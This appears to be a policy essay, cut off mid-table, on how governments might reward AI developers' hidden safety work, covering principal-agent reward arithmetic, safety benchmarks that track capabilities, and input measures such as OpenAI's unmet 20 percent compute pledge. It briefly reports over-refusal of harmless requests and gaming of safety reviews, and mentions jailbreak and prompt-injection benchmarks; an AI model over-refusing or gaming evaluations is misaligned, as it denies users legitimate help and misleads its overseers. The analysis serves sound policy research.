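# Rewarding AI safety effort that regulators cannot directly observe

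## The problem: paying for work that outsiders cannot see

AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. A company does this work when it tests a new model for dangerous abilities before release, trains the model to refuse help with weapons or fraud, guards the model's files against theft, or watches what the model does once customers have it. A government that wants more of this work can order companies to do it, punish them when something goes wrong, or reward those that do it well. Governments have tried rewards least. A reward has to depend on something officials can check, but most of what makes safety work good or bad happens inside the company.

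Economists use the principal-agent model to study situations in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work that the principal cannot observe. They developed it for cases such as insurance, employment and sharecropping. Hardly any government yet rewards AI safety effort that it cannot observe, so there is almost no direct evidence, and the model's results apply to AI safety only by analogy.

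### Why developers are likely to do too little

A developer pays the whole cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit. Many of the people an AI system can hurt are neither its developers nor its customers. One example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the use of AI to generate intimate images of people without their consent, which causes the victims psychological and social harm. Companies have even less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

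Each developer's care also protects its rivals, who pay nothing for it. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, since a disaster might turn the public and then the government against every developer. The protected rivals are free riders, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines as those who receive a benefit without contributing to its cost.

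Developers would do some safety work even if governments did not intervene. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing businesses build products on it. Only the businesses bear the cost of accidents, but the supplier still has a reason to make the model safer, because the businesses will pay a higher fee for a safer one. The supplier does not collect the whole gain, however, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The businesses, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, for which the supplier's underinvestment is probably worse, because customers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers.

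Developers also have a reputational reason to invest in safety, because releasing risky models may lose them their users' trust, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking when that report appeared, and the argument that developers underinvest still rests mostly on theory and on evidence from other industries.

The theory goes back to the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued that the members of a large group will not voluntarily provide a good they all share, even if they all want it. A member who contributes gives up the whole contribution but receives only a small fraction of what it produces. Olson made an exception for small groups, where members can notice what the others do. These groups may provide some of the good, though usually less than the best amount. Frontier AI has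 only a handful of leading developers, so they probably count as a small group, and we can't tell from theory alone how much safety they will provide.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to advance their capabilities while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the leader passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the only equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing) is for both to race. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only mutual restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their newest capabilities, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds. The model concerns the pace of development and takes safety progress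 as given. It also assumes that a disaster would ruin the firms themselves, but a developer whose mistakes would mostly hurt outsiders has less reason to hold back.

At least one developer describes its own position in these terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, to a "collective action problem". The first version had committed the company to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company justified the change in February 2026 by arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. A company has an obvious interest in explaining a weaker promise this way, though Olson's theory would also predict this explanation.

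### Selective incentives

Olson's remedy was the selective incentive, a benefit that goes only to those who contribute to a shared good or a penalty that falls only on those who do not. A payment to careful developers can serve as one, but a safer industry cannot, because careless developers enjoy it as much as careful ones. Olson added that the incentive must be worth more to a member than that member's share of the cost.

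Governments can offer several benefits of this kind:

- money, as a grant, a prize or a tax credit;
- lighter legal liability when a product causes harm;
- preference in government contracts;
- faster approval of new products.

Each reward has some dollar value to the developer, and its effect on incentives depends on that value. A penalty of the same value would give a developer an equally strong incentive but would affect the public budget differently, because the government pays a reward every time a developer complies but pays for punishment only when one does not.

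Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act in the US Congress in June 2025. The bill would protect AI developers from lawsuits over their software's mistakes if they meet disclosure requirements, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. It would reward disclosure, which an official can check by reading what the company published, rather than the safety work itself.

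Other American proposals impose duties instead. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies that train frontier models to write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill, which borrows language from California's recent AI laws according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would also require developers to undergo regular review by registered outsiders. Neither proposal offers a reward, but a legally required review would be an obvious thing to attach one to.

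### What the government does not know

A government that offers a reward for a thorough safety programme faces three separate obstacles, and removing one may not help with the others.

**Hidden effort**, which economists also call moral hazard, is work whose amount or quality the payer cannot see. A developer may report that a team spent three months trying to make a model misbehave, but the report can look much the same whether the team searched hard or made only a token effort.

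**Hidden type**, or adverse selection, is a fact about a developer that the developer knows and the regulator does not, such as how much safety work costs the developer. One company may already have the staff and tools for a safety programme, while another would have to hire people and delay a launch. The regulator would not know about this difference even if it could watch every hour of the work.

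Because disasters are rare, the problem cannot be solved by simply waiting and paying the developers whose models cause none. If a careless developer would get through a year without a disaster 999 times in 1,000, a clean record is almost no evidence of care.

### The smallest reward that works

A short calculation shows how large a reward has to be when effort is hidden. Let R be the reward for passing a safety review. A developer that did the safety work passes with probability h, and one that did not passes with probability l, the chance of a false pass. The work costs c, minus any direct gain to the developer, such as the higher fees in Tsoy's model.

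A developer that does the work expects to gain hR − c, and one that skips it expects lR. Doing the work is therefore worthwhile only if hR − c is at least lR, which rearranges to

R(h − l) ≥ c.

The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by how much the work raises the chance of getting it. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the same rule for members of a team: the payment that makes effort worthwhile is the cost of the effort divided by how much it raises the chance of success.

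Suppose a safety programme costs $40 million, with h = 0.9 and l = 0.6. The work raises the developer's chance of passing by 0.3, so the reward must be at least $40 million ÷ 0.3, or about $133 million. A reward of $50 million would not motivate the developer to do the work, even though it exceeds the cost, because the developer would expect $5 million from doing the work (0.9 × 50 − 40) and $30 million from skipping it (0.6 × 50).

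Even the right reward, $133 million, is expensive, because the government expects to pay $120 million for $40 million of work. The developer expects to keep the other $80 million, the same amount it could have expected from doing nothing and hoping for a false pass.

The figures become much worse as l approaches h:

| Chance of a false pass (l) | Gap (h − l) | Smallest reward | Government's expected payment |
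|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | $44 million | $40 million |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | $67 million | $60 million |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | $133 million | $120 million |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | $400 million | $360 million |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | $4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 0.9 | 0 | none is enough | – |

In the last row, the review cannot distinguish the two developers, so a bigger reward raises the payoff from skipping the work as much as the payoff from doing it. Dütting and colleagues state the general result that no contract can induce an action if another action, or mixture of actions, takes less effort and leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The gap can also shrink over time, because developers have a reason to learn how to pass without doing the work, and each one that succeeds raises l.

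The calculation treats safety as a single task, but paying for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest (the multitask problem). It also assumes that a developer loses nothing by failing. Any money the developer forfeited on failure, such as a bond, would count towards R.

A developer's hidden type is its cost, c. Suppose the same programme would cost three developers $10 million, $40 million and $90 million, and the review works equally well on all of them. The smallest sufficient rewards are $33 million, $133 million and $300 million. A regulator that cannot tell the developers apart and offers each $133 million pays the lowest-cost developer $100 million more than necessary and gets no work from the highest-cost one.

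The same arithmetic shows why rare harm is a poor basis for payment. Suppose the government drops the review and pays R to any developer whose model causes no disaster that year. If a careful developer never causes one and a careless developer does so with probability 1 in 1,000, then h − l is 0.001, and R must be at least $40 billion to induce a developer to run the $40 million programme.

Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, proved a related limit. In their model, an agent receives a share of the value it creates for the principal, and nothing if harm occurs. Because the share cannot exceed 100 percent, no share is large enough to make the agent careful if the chance that carelessness causes harm is below the cost of safety divided by the largest value the agent can be expected to create. For a safety programme that costs $40 million and a service worth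 $10 billion, the cut-off is a 0.4 percent chance of harm.

Inspections can get around this limit. Suppose the principal inspects with a probability of 30 percent, an inspection always reveals whether the agent took precautions, and a careless agent who is caught gets nothing. With the chance of disaster still at 1 in 1,000, the payment needed for the $40 million programme falls from $40 billion to about $133 million. This assumes inspectors never make mistakes, which is generous for AI, and less reliable inspections would require a larger payment.

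### Which signals to use

A regulator will usually have several imperfect signals of effort, such as test results, staff interviews and incident reports. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that payment should depend on a signal if and only if it provides information about effort that the measures already in the contract do not. This result is now known as the informativeness principle. Even a very noisy signal can be worth using, provided that it costs nothing to obtain.

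Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. Some breakdowns come from a part he cannot control. If the owner finds out which part failed, she can pay him more when it was that one, and they can both end up better off. Investigations of AI incidents would serve the same purpose if they separated the incidents a developer could have prevented from those it could not.

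In the $40 million example, the government could add a second, weaker check, independent of the review, which a developer passes with probability 0.9 if it did the work and 0.8 if it did not. Used alone, this check would require a reward of $400 million. If the government pays only developers that pass both, h becomes 0.81 and l becomes 0.48. The smallest reward falls to $121 million, and the expected payment falls from $120 million to $98 million. If a coin toss, which carries no information, replaces the weak check, the smallest reward is $267 million, double what the review alone requires. The developer collects it half as often, so the expected payment is $120 million, as it was with the review alone.

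Holmstrom, however, assumed an agent who dislikes risk, and Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk. Such an agent can take on the whole result, good or bad, and then has every reason to be careful. An AI developer cannot do this for a catastrophe, because limited liability (the limit that the law or its own assets set on what it can be made to pay) stops it from covering the loss. Dütting and colleagues build such a limit into their model by ruling out payments from the agent to the principal. The calculations for the $40 million programme do the same, which is why the second check saves money there even though the developer cares only about its average gain.

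A regulator cannot tell from the principle how much a signal is worth, and in practice every signal costs something to collect. Holmstrom suggested reducing this cost by gathering the extra information only when the outcome is bad, or by gathering it at random. A regulator could, for instance, review a developer's internal testing records after a serious incident, and otherwise review those of a few developers chosen at random each year.

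## Deciding what counts as safety work

A government that wants to reward safety work first has to define it. This is hard because much of what makes a model safer also makes it more useful, and developers already have strong commercial reasons to do that. If the definition includes too much capabilities work (work that enables a model to do more, whether or not it also makes the model safer), the government ends up paying developers to build the products they sell. If the definition is too strict, the government fails to reward some of the work that protects people.

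### Where the two kinds of work overlap

Training on human preferences is hard to classify. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they chose. Supporters count this as safety work because it makes a model easier to direct towards the goals people set. But people also prefer answers from smarter models, and many of the preferences concern business tasks such as writing code and summarising documents. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out both arguments in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that preference training gave developers an easy way to safety-wash, which means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it adds little or nothing to it.

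Researchers disagree in the same way about scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise a system that knows more than they do, for example by spotting subtly malicious code that they couldn't have written themselves. However, developers also need good supervision to train stronger systems, so the same methods may speed up progress in capabilities. Ren and colleagues reported that researchers were increasingly using the term for methods that make models better at mathematics.

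Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) includes it in a safety research programme because it may reveal unexpected behaviour that external testing would miss. The programme description also mentions improving a system's performance by directly adapting its internal logic, which could equally be capabilities work.

Securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is much easier to classify as safety work. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and protecting the weights doesn't make the model more capable. Developers would do some of this work without a reward, because the weights are their most valuable property.

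Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, also counts mostly as safety work because it restricts what users can get from the model. But it can teach the model to refuse harmless requests too, which makes the model less useful without making it safer.

The same ability can be both useful and dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of chemistry skills, which let a model tutor students but also let it help someone do harm. GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-2, but it may be less safe, because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon.

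### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues thought arguments of this kind could not settle the matter, since each tends to have an equally convincing counterargument. They proposed measuring how closely scores on a safety benchmark (a standard test of some safety property) follow a model's general ability.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This stops a benchmark from counting for more just because its scores are more spread out.

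They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. If w_j is the weight on benchmark j, the capabilities score of model i is

capabilities score_i = Σ_j B_ij w_j.

This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' results. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small one, scored −7.56.

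Finally, they set the sign of each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated the Spearman correlation between its scores and the capabilities scores. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 100 percent if they are identical and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose five models, listed from least to most capable, rank 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a safety benchmark, where 1st is the least safe. The two rankings differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 places, and the squares of these differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.8, or 80 percent. A developer could probably improve its score on this benchmark simply by training a more capable model.

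Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 percent as low. As an example of a high correlation, they cited the 81.5 percent between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
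| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA (used in oversight research) | answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | resists prompts written to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
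| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks studied were closely tied to general capabilities. The computing power used in training predicted many of the scores about as well as capabilities did, with correlations of 79.8 percent for MT-Bench and 81.6 percent for ETHICS. A reward based on either benchmark would largely pay developers for training bigger models.

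More capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon, so developers will not fix these problems just by making models more capable. But a benchmark with a strong negative correlation with capabilities is still not independent of them. The least capable models get the best scores on WMDP, so a government that paid for the score alone would be paying for weak models.

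Small differences in a formula can decide whether a benchmark counts as a measure of safety. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. Ren and colleagues tested two common measures of calibration on the same language models. The root mean square calibration error had a correlation of 20.1 percent with accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 percent. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a model can improve its Brier score without becoming better calibrated. A regulation that rewarded "better calibration" without naming the formula would let developers choose the Brier score.

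Ren and colleagues warned that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned scores by coin toss would have a correlation near zero but measure nothing.

A high correlation can also mislead, because it is evidence against the benchmark and not necessarily against the work. GPQA's 77.7 percent correlation makes it a poor measure of progress in oversight, but oversight methods might still catch errors that no benchmark covers. Ren and colleagues described many of these methods as repackaged capabilities work, which the correlations alone can't establish. They left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, and they did not test the security of model weights.

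### What the 2026 studies add

Using a correlation as a legal test assumes that it stays roughly the same when someone else measures it. In July, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) published evidence that it may not, in *Safety, or Just Capability?* They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, the model labels records of what agents did as safe or unsafe. The other three benchmarks test how the model itself behaves as an agent. AgentHarm gives it harmful tasks, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant malicious instructions in the material it works with.

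For 20 of the models, Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge results with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.76 for R-Judge's headline score, but only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe. Under Ren and colleagues' cut-off of 0.40, R-Judge would count as a separate safety measure if judged by specificity, but not if judged by its headline score. The result depended just as much on which models were tested. For the first nine, the correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85, so a regulator who had stopped there would have concluded that R-Judge failed on specificity.

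A program that labelled every R-Judge record unsafe would get a headline score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, without distinguishing safe records from unsafe ones. AgentHarm treats a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the ability to complete the task. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score (0.89) of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, but it recognised only 4 percent of R-Judge's safe records as safe.

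Wang and colleagues at first saw signs of a trade-off between AgentHarm scores and R-Judge specificity, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, and a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. There are only a handful of leading developers, so a regulator who compared only their current models would often see patterns that were due to chance.

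Some results were more encouraging. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, succeed. The estimate is imprecise (the 95 percent interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97), and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. Still, the correlation suggests that a narrowly defined safety property can show up in more than one test.

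They also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who had made them. Among developers with at least three models in a larger sample, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in one safety test and more than half in another. Each developer had few models, and the comparison cannot show what caused the differences. Still, these results suggest that capabilities don't completely determine safety. If they did, a reward for safety effort could not change how safe a model was at a given level of capability.

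A legal test would also need "safety" to mean something reasonably consistent. In August, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability, taking into account each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for common factors behind the results of the 134 models with complete scores.

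A single factor explained only 47 percent of the variation, while three factors explained 77 percent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues called these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01), so a developer could improve one without changing the other.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests, ranked models very similarly (correlation 0.89). Both had strong negative correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. A developer can therefore raise an average safety score by making its model refuse more requests, harmful or not. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests and only one tests needless refusal. On a simple average of those six, a model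 that refused every request would score 83 percent. A model that refused 75 percent of harmful requests and answered 90 percent of harmless ones would score 78 percent.

The five benchmarks for refusing harmful requests fell under three different factors. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third benchmark fell under refusal strictness, another under truthfulness, and AdvBench under contextual harm. AdvBench and Health-ORSC were the only benchmarks under contextual harm, and the only two that the researchers scored by searching the answers for set strings of text, so this factor may partly reflect the scoring method rather than safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't settle whether there are two factors or three.

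In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues found that scoring methods have this kind of effect more widely. They collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked models in the same order. Capability benchmarks generally did, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were near zero or negative.

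Desai and colleagues then looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted a model's answers both from one shared ability and from a separate ability for each benchmark. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved predictions by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label and 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label. Both gains are small, but the safety benchmarks clearly had less in common.

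Scoring method was a better predictor than label of which benchmarks gave similar rankings, at least among those for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Some benchmarks also seemed mislabelled. Rankings on the accuracy version of BBQ, a bias benchmark, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had already criticised developers for reporting one part of BBQ as a safety result when its correlation with capabilities was 76.8 percent. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result in commercial model releases.

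Benchmarks may disagree even when each is well made. Desai and colleagues point out that safety may have many dimensions and may depend on the user, the task and the setting. Whatever the reason for the disagreement, if a law rewards "improvements in safety" without specifying which ones, a developer will choose the benchmark on which it looks best. It would be safer for the law to name specific behaviours, such as refusing requests for help with weapons while still answering ordinary chemistry questions.

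### Work that improves both

One objection is that work should not have to be separable from capability gains to count as safety work. Work can make a model both safer and more capable, and it protects people whether or not the developer also benefits. If oversight methods are the only way to supervise very capable systems, it would be strange to deny them a reward because they are also useful in training. Some researchers add that a model's abilities may carry over to unfamiliar situations better than its good behaviour does, so safety would need its own work even if safety and capability improve together in tests.

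Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves as models become more capable, developers will probably deliver it anyway, so researchers should concentrate on problems that will remain. They also argue that more capability can raise other risks. A larger model may repeat fewer misconceptions but know more about biological weapons, so it isn't necessarily safer overall.

The first answer is about additionality, the share of rewarded work that developers would not have done without the reward. The earlier $40 million safety programme needed a reward of at least $133 million. If the same work also made the model more capable and brought in $30 million of extra profit, its net cost would be $10 million, and a reward of $33 million would be enough. If the extra profit were $45 million, the developer would do the work without any reward.

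Work that improves both safety and capability can deserve a reward, but usually a smaller one, and none if sales already cover its cost. The regulator would also have to consider whether the added capability creates new dangers. A correlation between safety and capability across models is not enough to judge either the reward or the dangers, because it describes how models differ, not what a particular piece of work changed.

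A more direct test would compare two versions of the same model, one with the safety technique and one without, on both safety and capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have tried to make holding the model constant a norm, but that others easily ignore such norms. A government could make the comparison a condition of payment. This would be expensive when the technique is part of the main training run, and it would not apply to work such as securing model weights.

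### Three ways to write the definition

The simplest option is to list eligible activities. The Center for AI Safety, where several of Ren's co-authors work, used a short list for its private competition, SafeBench. *AISN #53* reports that SafeBench awarded $250,000 to eight new benchmarks in four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications.

With a list, developers know in advance what will qualify, but a broad heading such as "alignment" also covers preference training, and companies can relabel ordinary spending to fit it. Lists also go out of date. ANLI, a test of how well models handle deliberately tricky sentences, may once have measured something distinct, but Ren and colleagues found that its scores correlated 81.5 percent with capabilities. A narrow list would also leave out useful work that nobody had thought of when officials wrote it.

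Another option is to test whether a project's safety gains are separable from general performance gains. NSF used such a test in 2023 in its programme for safe AI systems, which funds researchers rather than rewarding developers. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, stated that safety requires more than improving accuracy and efficiency. As quoted in *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, it excluded proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard tasks. NSF later announced $10.9 million of funding under the programme, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. SafeBench added a similar condition to its list. Its announcement, *$250K in Prizes*, required entries to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities".

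NSF's version leaves reviewers to decide what "primarily" means. A numerical cut-off would be more predictable, but it would exclude valuable work that improves both safety and capabilities, and admit useless work unrelated to capabilities. The R-Judge results also show that the outcome can depend on which score and models the regulator picks.

The remaining option is to let experts judge each case. They can consider work that has no benchmark and ask what a project changed. But Ren and colleagues observe that people often accept research as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Experts who rely on reputation would favour established teams. Their decisions would also be harder to predict, so the reward would have to be larger even if they were unbiased. In the $40 million example, a panel that rejected a quarter of applications at random would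 raise the smallest sufficient reward from $133 million to $178 million, because developers would collect it less often.

The choice of definition can matter more than anything else in the scheme. Imagine a developer that spends $120 million on the five kinds of work described above:

| Work | Cost | Broad list | Correlation below 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | $50 million | eligible | not eligible |
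| Oversight of stronger models | $20 million | eligible | not eligible |
| Interpretability | $10 million | eligible | no accepted benchmark |
| Security of model weights | $30 million | eligible | no accepted benchmark |
| Refusal training | $10 million | eligible | eligible |

Under the list, all $120 million qualifies. Under the correlation test, $10 million qualifies if every activity must pass, and $50 million if the regulator exempts work that has no benchmark. An expert panel might accept the same $50 million and, depending on its members, might also accept the $20 million for oversight.

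A regulator can use different methods for different kinds of work. It could list the security of model weights and interpretability work that looks for faults as safety work. For preference and refusal training, it could require a comparison of the model with and without the technique. Oversight of stronger models would probably still need expert judgment, since current benchmarks for it mostly measure capabilities.

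## Paying for inputs: spending, staff and computing power

Once a regulator has decided what counts as safety work, the simplest approach is to pay developers for how much of it they do. An input measure counts what a developer puts into safety, such as money, staff or computing power. Many governments already pay for inputs through tax breaks for research, and the best evidence on how companies inflate such measures comes from a tax break in China.

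### The case for inputs

Auditors can already check inputs, because large companies keep records of their payments, employees and machines, and accountants know how to examine them. The regulator must define safety work, but it doesn't have to choose among benchmarks that give conflicting results about which models are safe.

Luck can also make a careful developer fail a safety review or a careless one pass, but it doesn't change what either of them spent. Rewarding inputs can therefore be much cheaper. The earlier $40 million safety programme needed a reward of $133 million, mainly because of false passes. If auditors could always tell whether the developer had spent the $40 million, a reward of $40 million would be enough.

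Paying back audited costs would also help with hidden type, because the regulator would not have to guess each developer's costs in advance. Developers whose programmes cost $10 million, $40 million and $90 million would each receive what they had spent. But none of them would have a reason to find a cheaper way to do the same work, and the regulator could not tell from the audited costs how thorough the work was.

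The savings also depend on preventing developers from counting other spending as safety spending. If a developer could pass off existing spending as safety work half the time, the smallest sufficient reward would double to $80 million.

### What the records can prove

**Money** is the easiest input to verify. Invoices and payroll records prove that a company made a payment, and its internal accounts assign the payment to a project. Suppliers, and sometimes the tax authority, also hold copies of the invoices. China's tax authority does, which makes it hard for firms there to invent research expenses outright, according to *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

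However, only the company decides how to divide shared costs such as rent, management and legal advice. If these total $100 million, and the safety team accounts for 5 percent of the payroll but 10 percent of the office space, the company could charge either $5 million or $10 million to safety, and genuine invoices would support either figure.

**Staff** numbers are harder to verify. Payroll records prove that the company employs someone, but only job descriptions and time records show what that person works on, and the company writes both. The Chinese tax break required research workers to make up at least 10 percent of a firm's workforce, and Chen and colleagues note that tax officials had difficulty checking what each employee did. An AI developer could count an engineer as a full-time safety employee even if she spent most of her week improving a model's coding skills. It could also rename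 an existing team so that its members counted as safety staff.

Reorganisations can distort a head count in either direction. Goldman (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI would fold its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far smarter than people, into its broader research. A count based on team names would have missed the whole team, even if every member had kept doing the same work. Departures matter more. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left, though that figure depends on who counted as safety staff.

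**Computing power** leaves a detailed record. The software that assigns jobs to chips logs where each job ran and for how long, and the developer holds these logs. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can see whether a job trains a model or serves customers, but it has more trouble telling safety research from capability research (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). A single job can also serve both purposes, as training on human preferences does, and a developer could log the whole run as safety work.

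Gan's model gives some reason to investigate this overlap. In one set of simulations, a regulator fixes the shares of computing power for safety, capabilities and customers before it knows how safety research works. In the worst case, the probability of catastrophe is 5.9 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known. Finding out in advance whether safety work also advances capabilities removes all of this extra risk, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive removes none. The simulations use assumed risks, so the numbers are only illustrative.

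### What developers disclose

Outsiders know very little about how much developers put into safety. One of the few published figures comes from Anthropic, which, according to Gan, estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety during one week of 2026. The estimate was based on "best-effort" labels for computing jobs.

Six percent of Anthropic's research computing is a smaller share of its total computing, because the company also uses its chips to serve customers. Gan cites an estimate that research and development used about 60 percent of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025. If that share was the same in 2026, safety would have received about 3.6 percent of the total. A single week could also be unrepresentative, since a developer may do much of its testing just before a release.

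Gan reports that Anthropic's 2026 registration statement for selling shares to the public said the company plans and assesses computing power as a whole, not by individual workload. An auditor could therefore confirm the total but would have no separate figure for safety to check.

American policy does little to fill the gap. Gan notes that the voluntary accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no amount of computing power for safety research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found that companies have no legal duty to disclose most information about how they automate their research or manage the resulting risks. The paper also describes disclosure duties in the proposed FRONTIER Act, but these do not cover safety inputs.

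Some outsiders have tried to estimate inputs from what companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to judge, from titles alone, which papers and blog posts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were about safety. It warns against comparing DeepMind directly with the other two, because DeepMind's titles came from an index of papers and the others' came from company blogs. Titles also don't show how much the work cost, so a short post counts as much as a year-long project.

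### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

When OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to 20 percent. The team got its computing power from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused the team's requests for more. The sources spoke anonymously, but Leike had already complained in public that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only 1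 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and writing that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about future ones. In the passages Kahn quotes, they neither confirmed nor disputed the shortage of computing power.

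One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the 20 percent, and suggested three possible readings. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023. The readings would then give the team very different amounts:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
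| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
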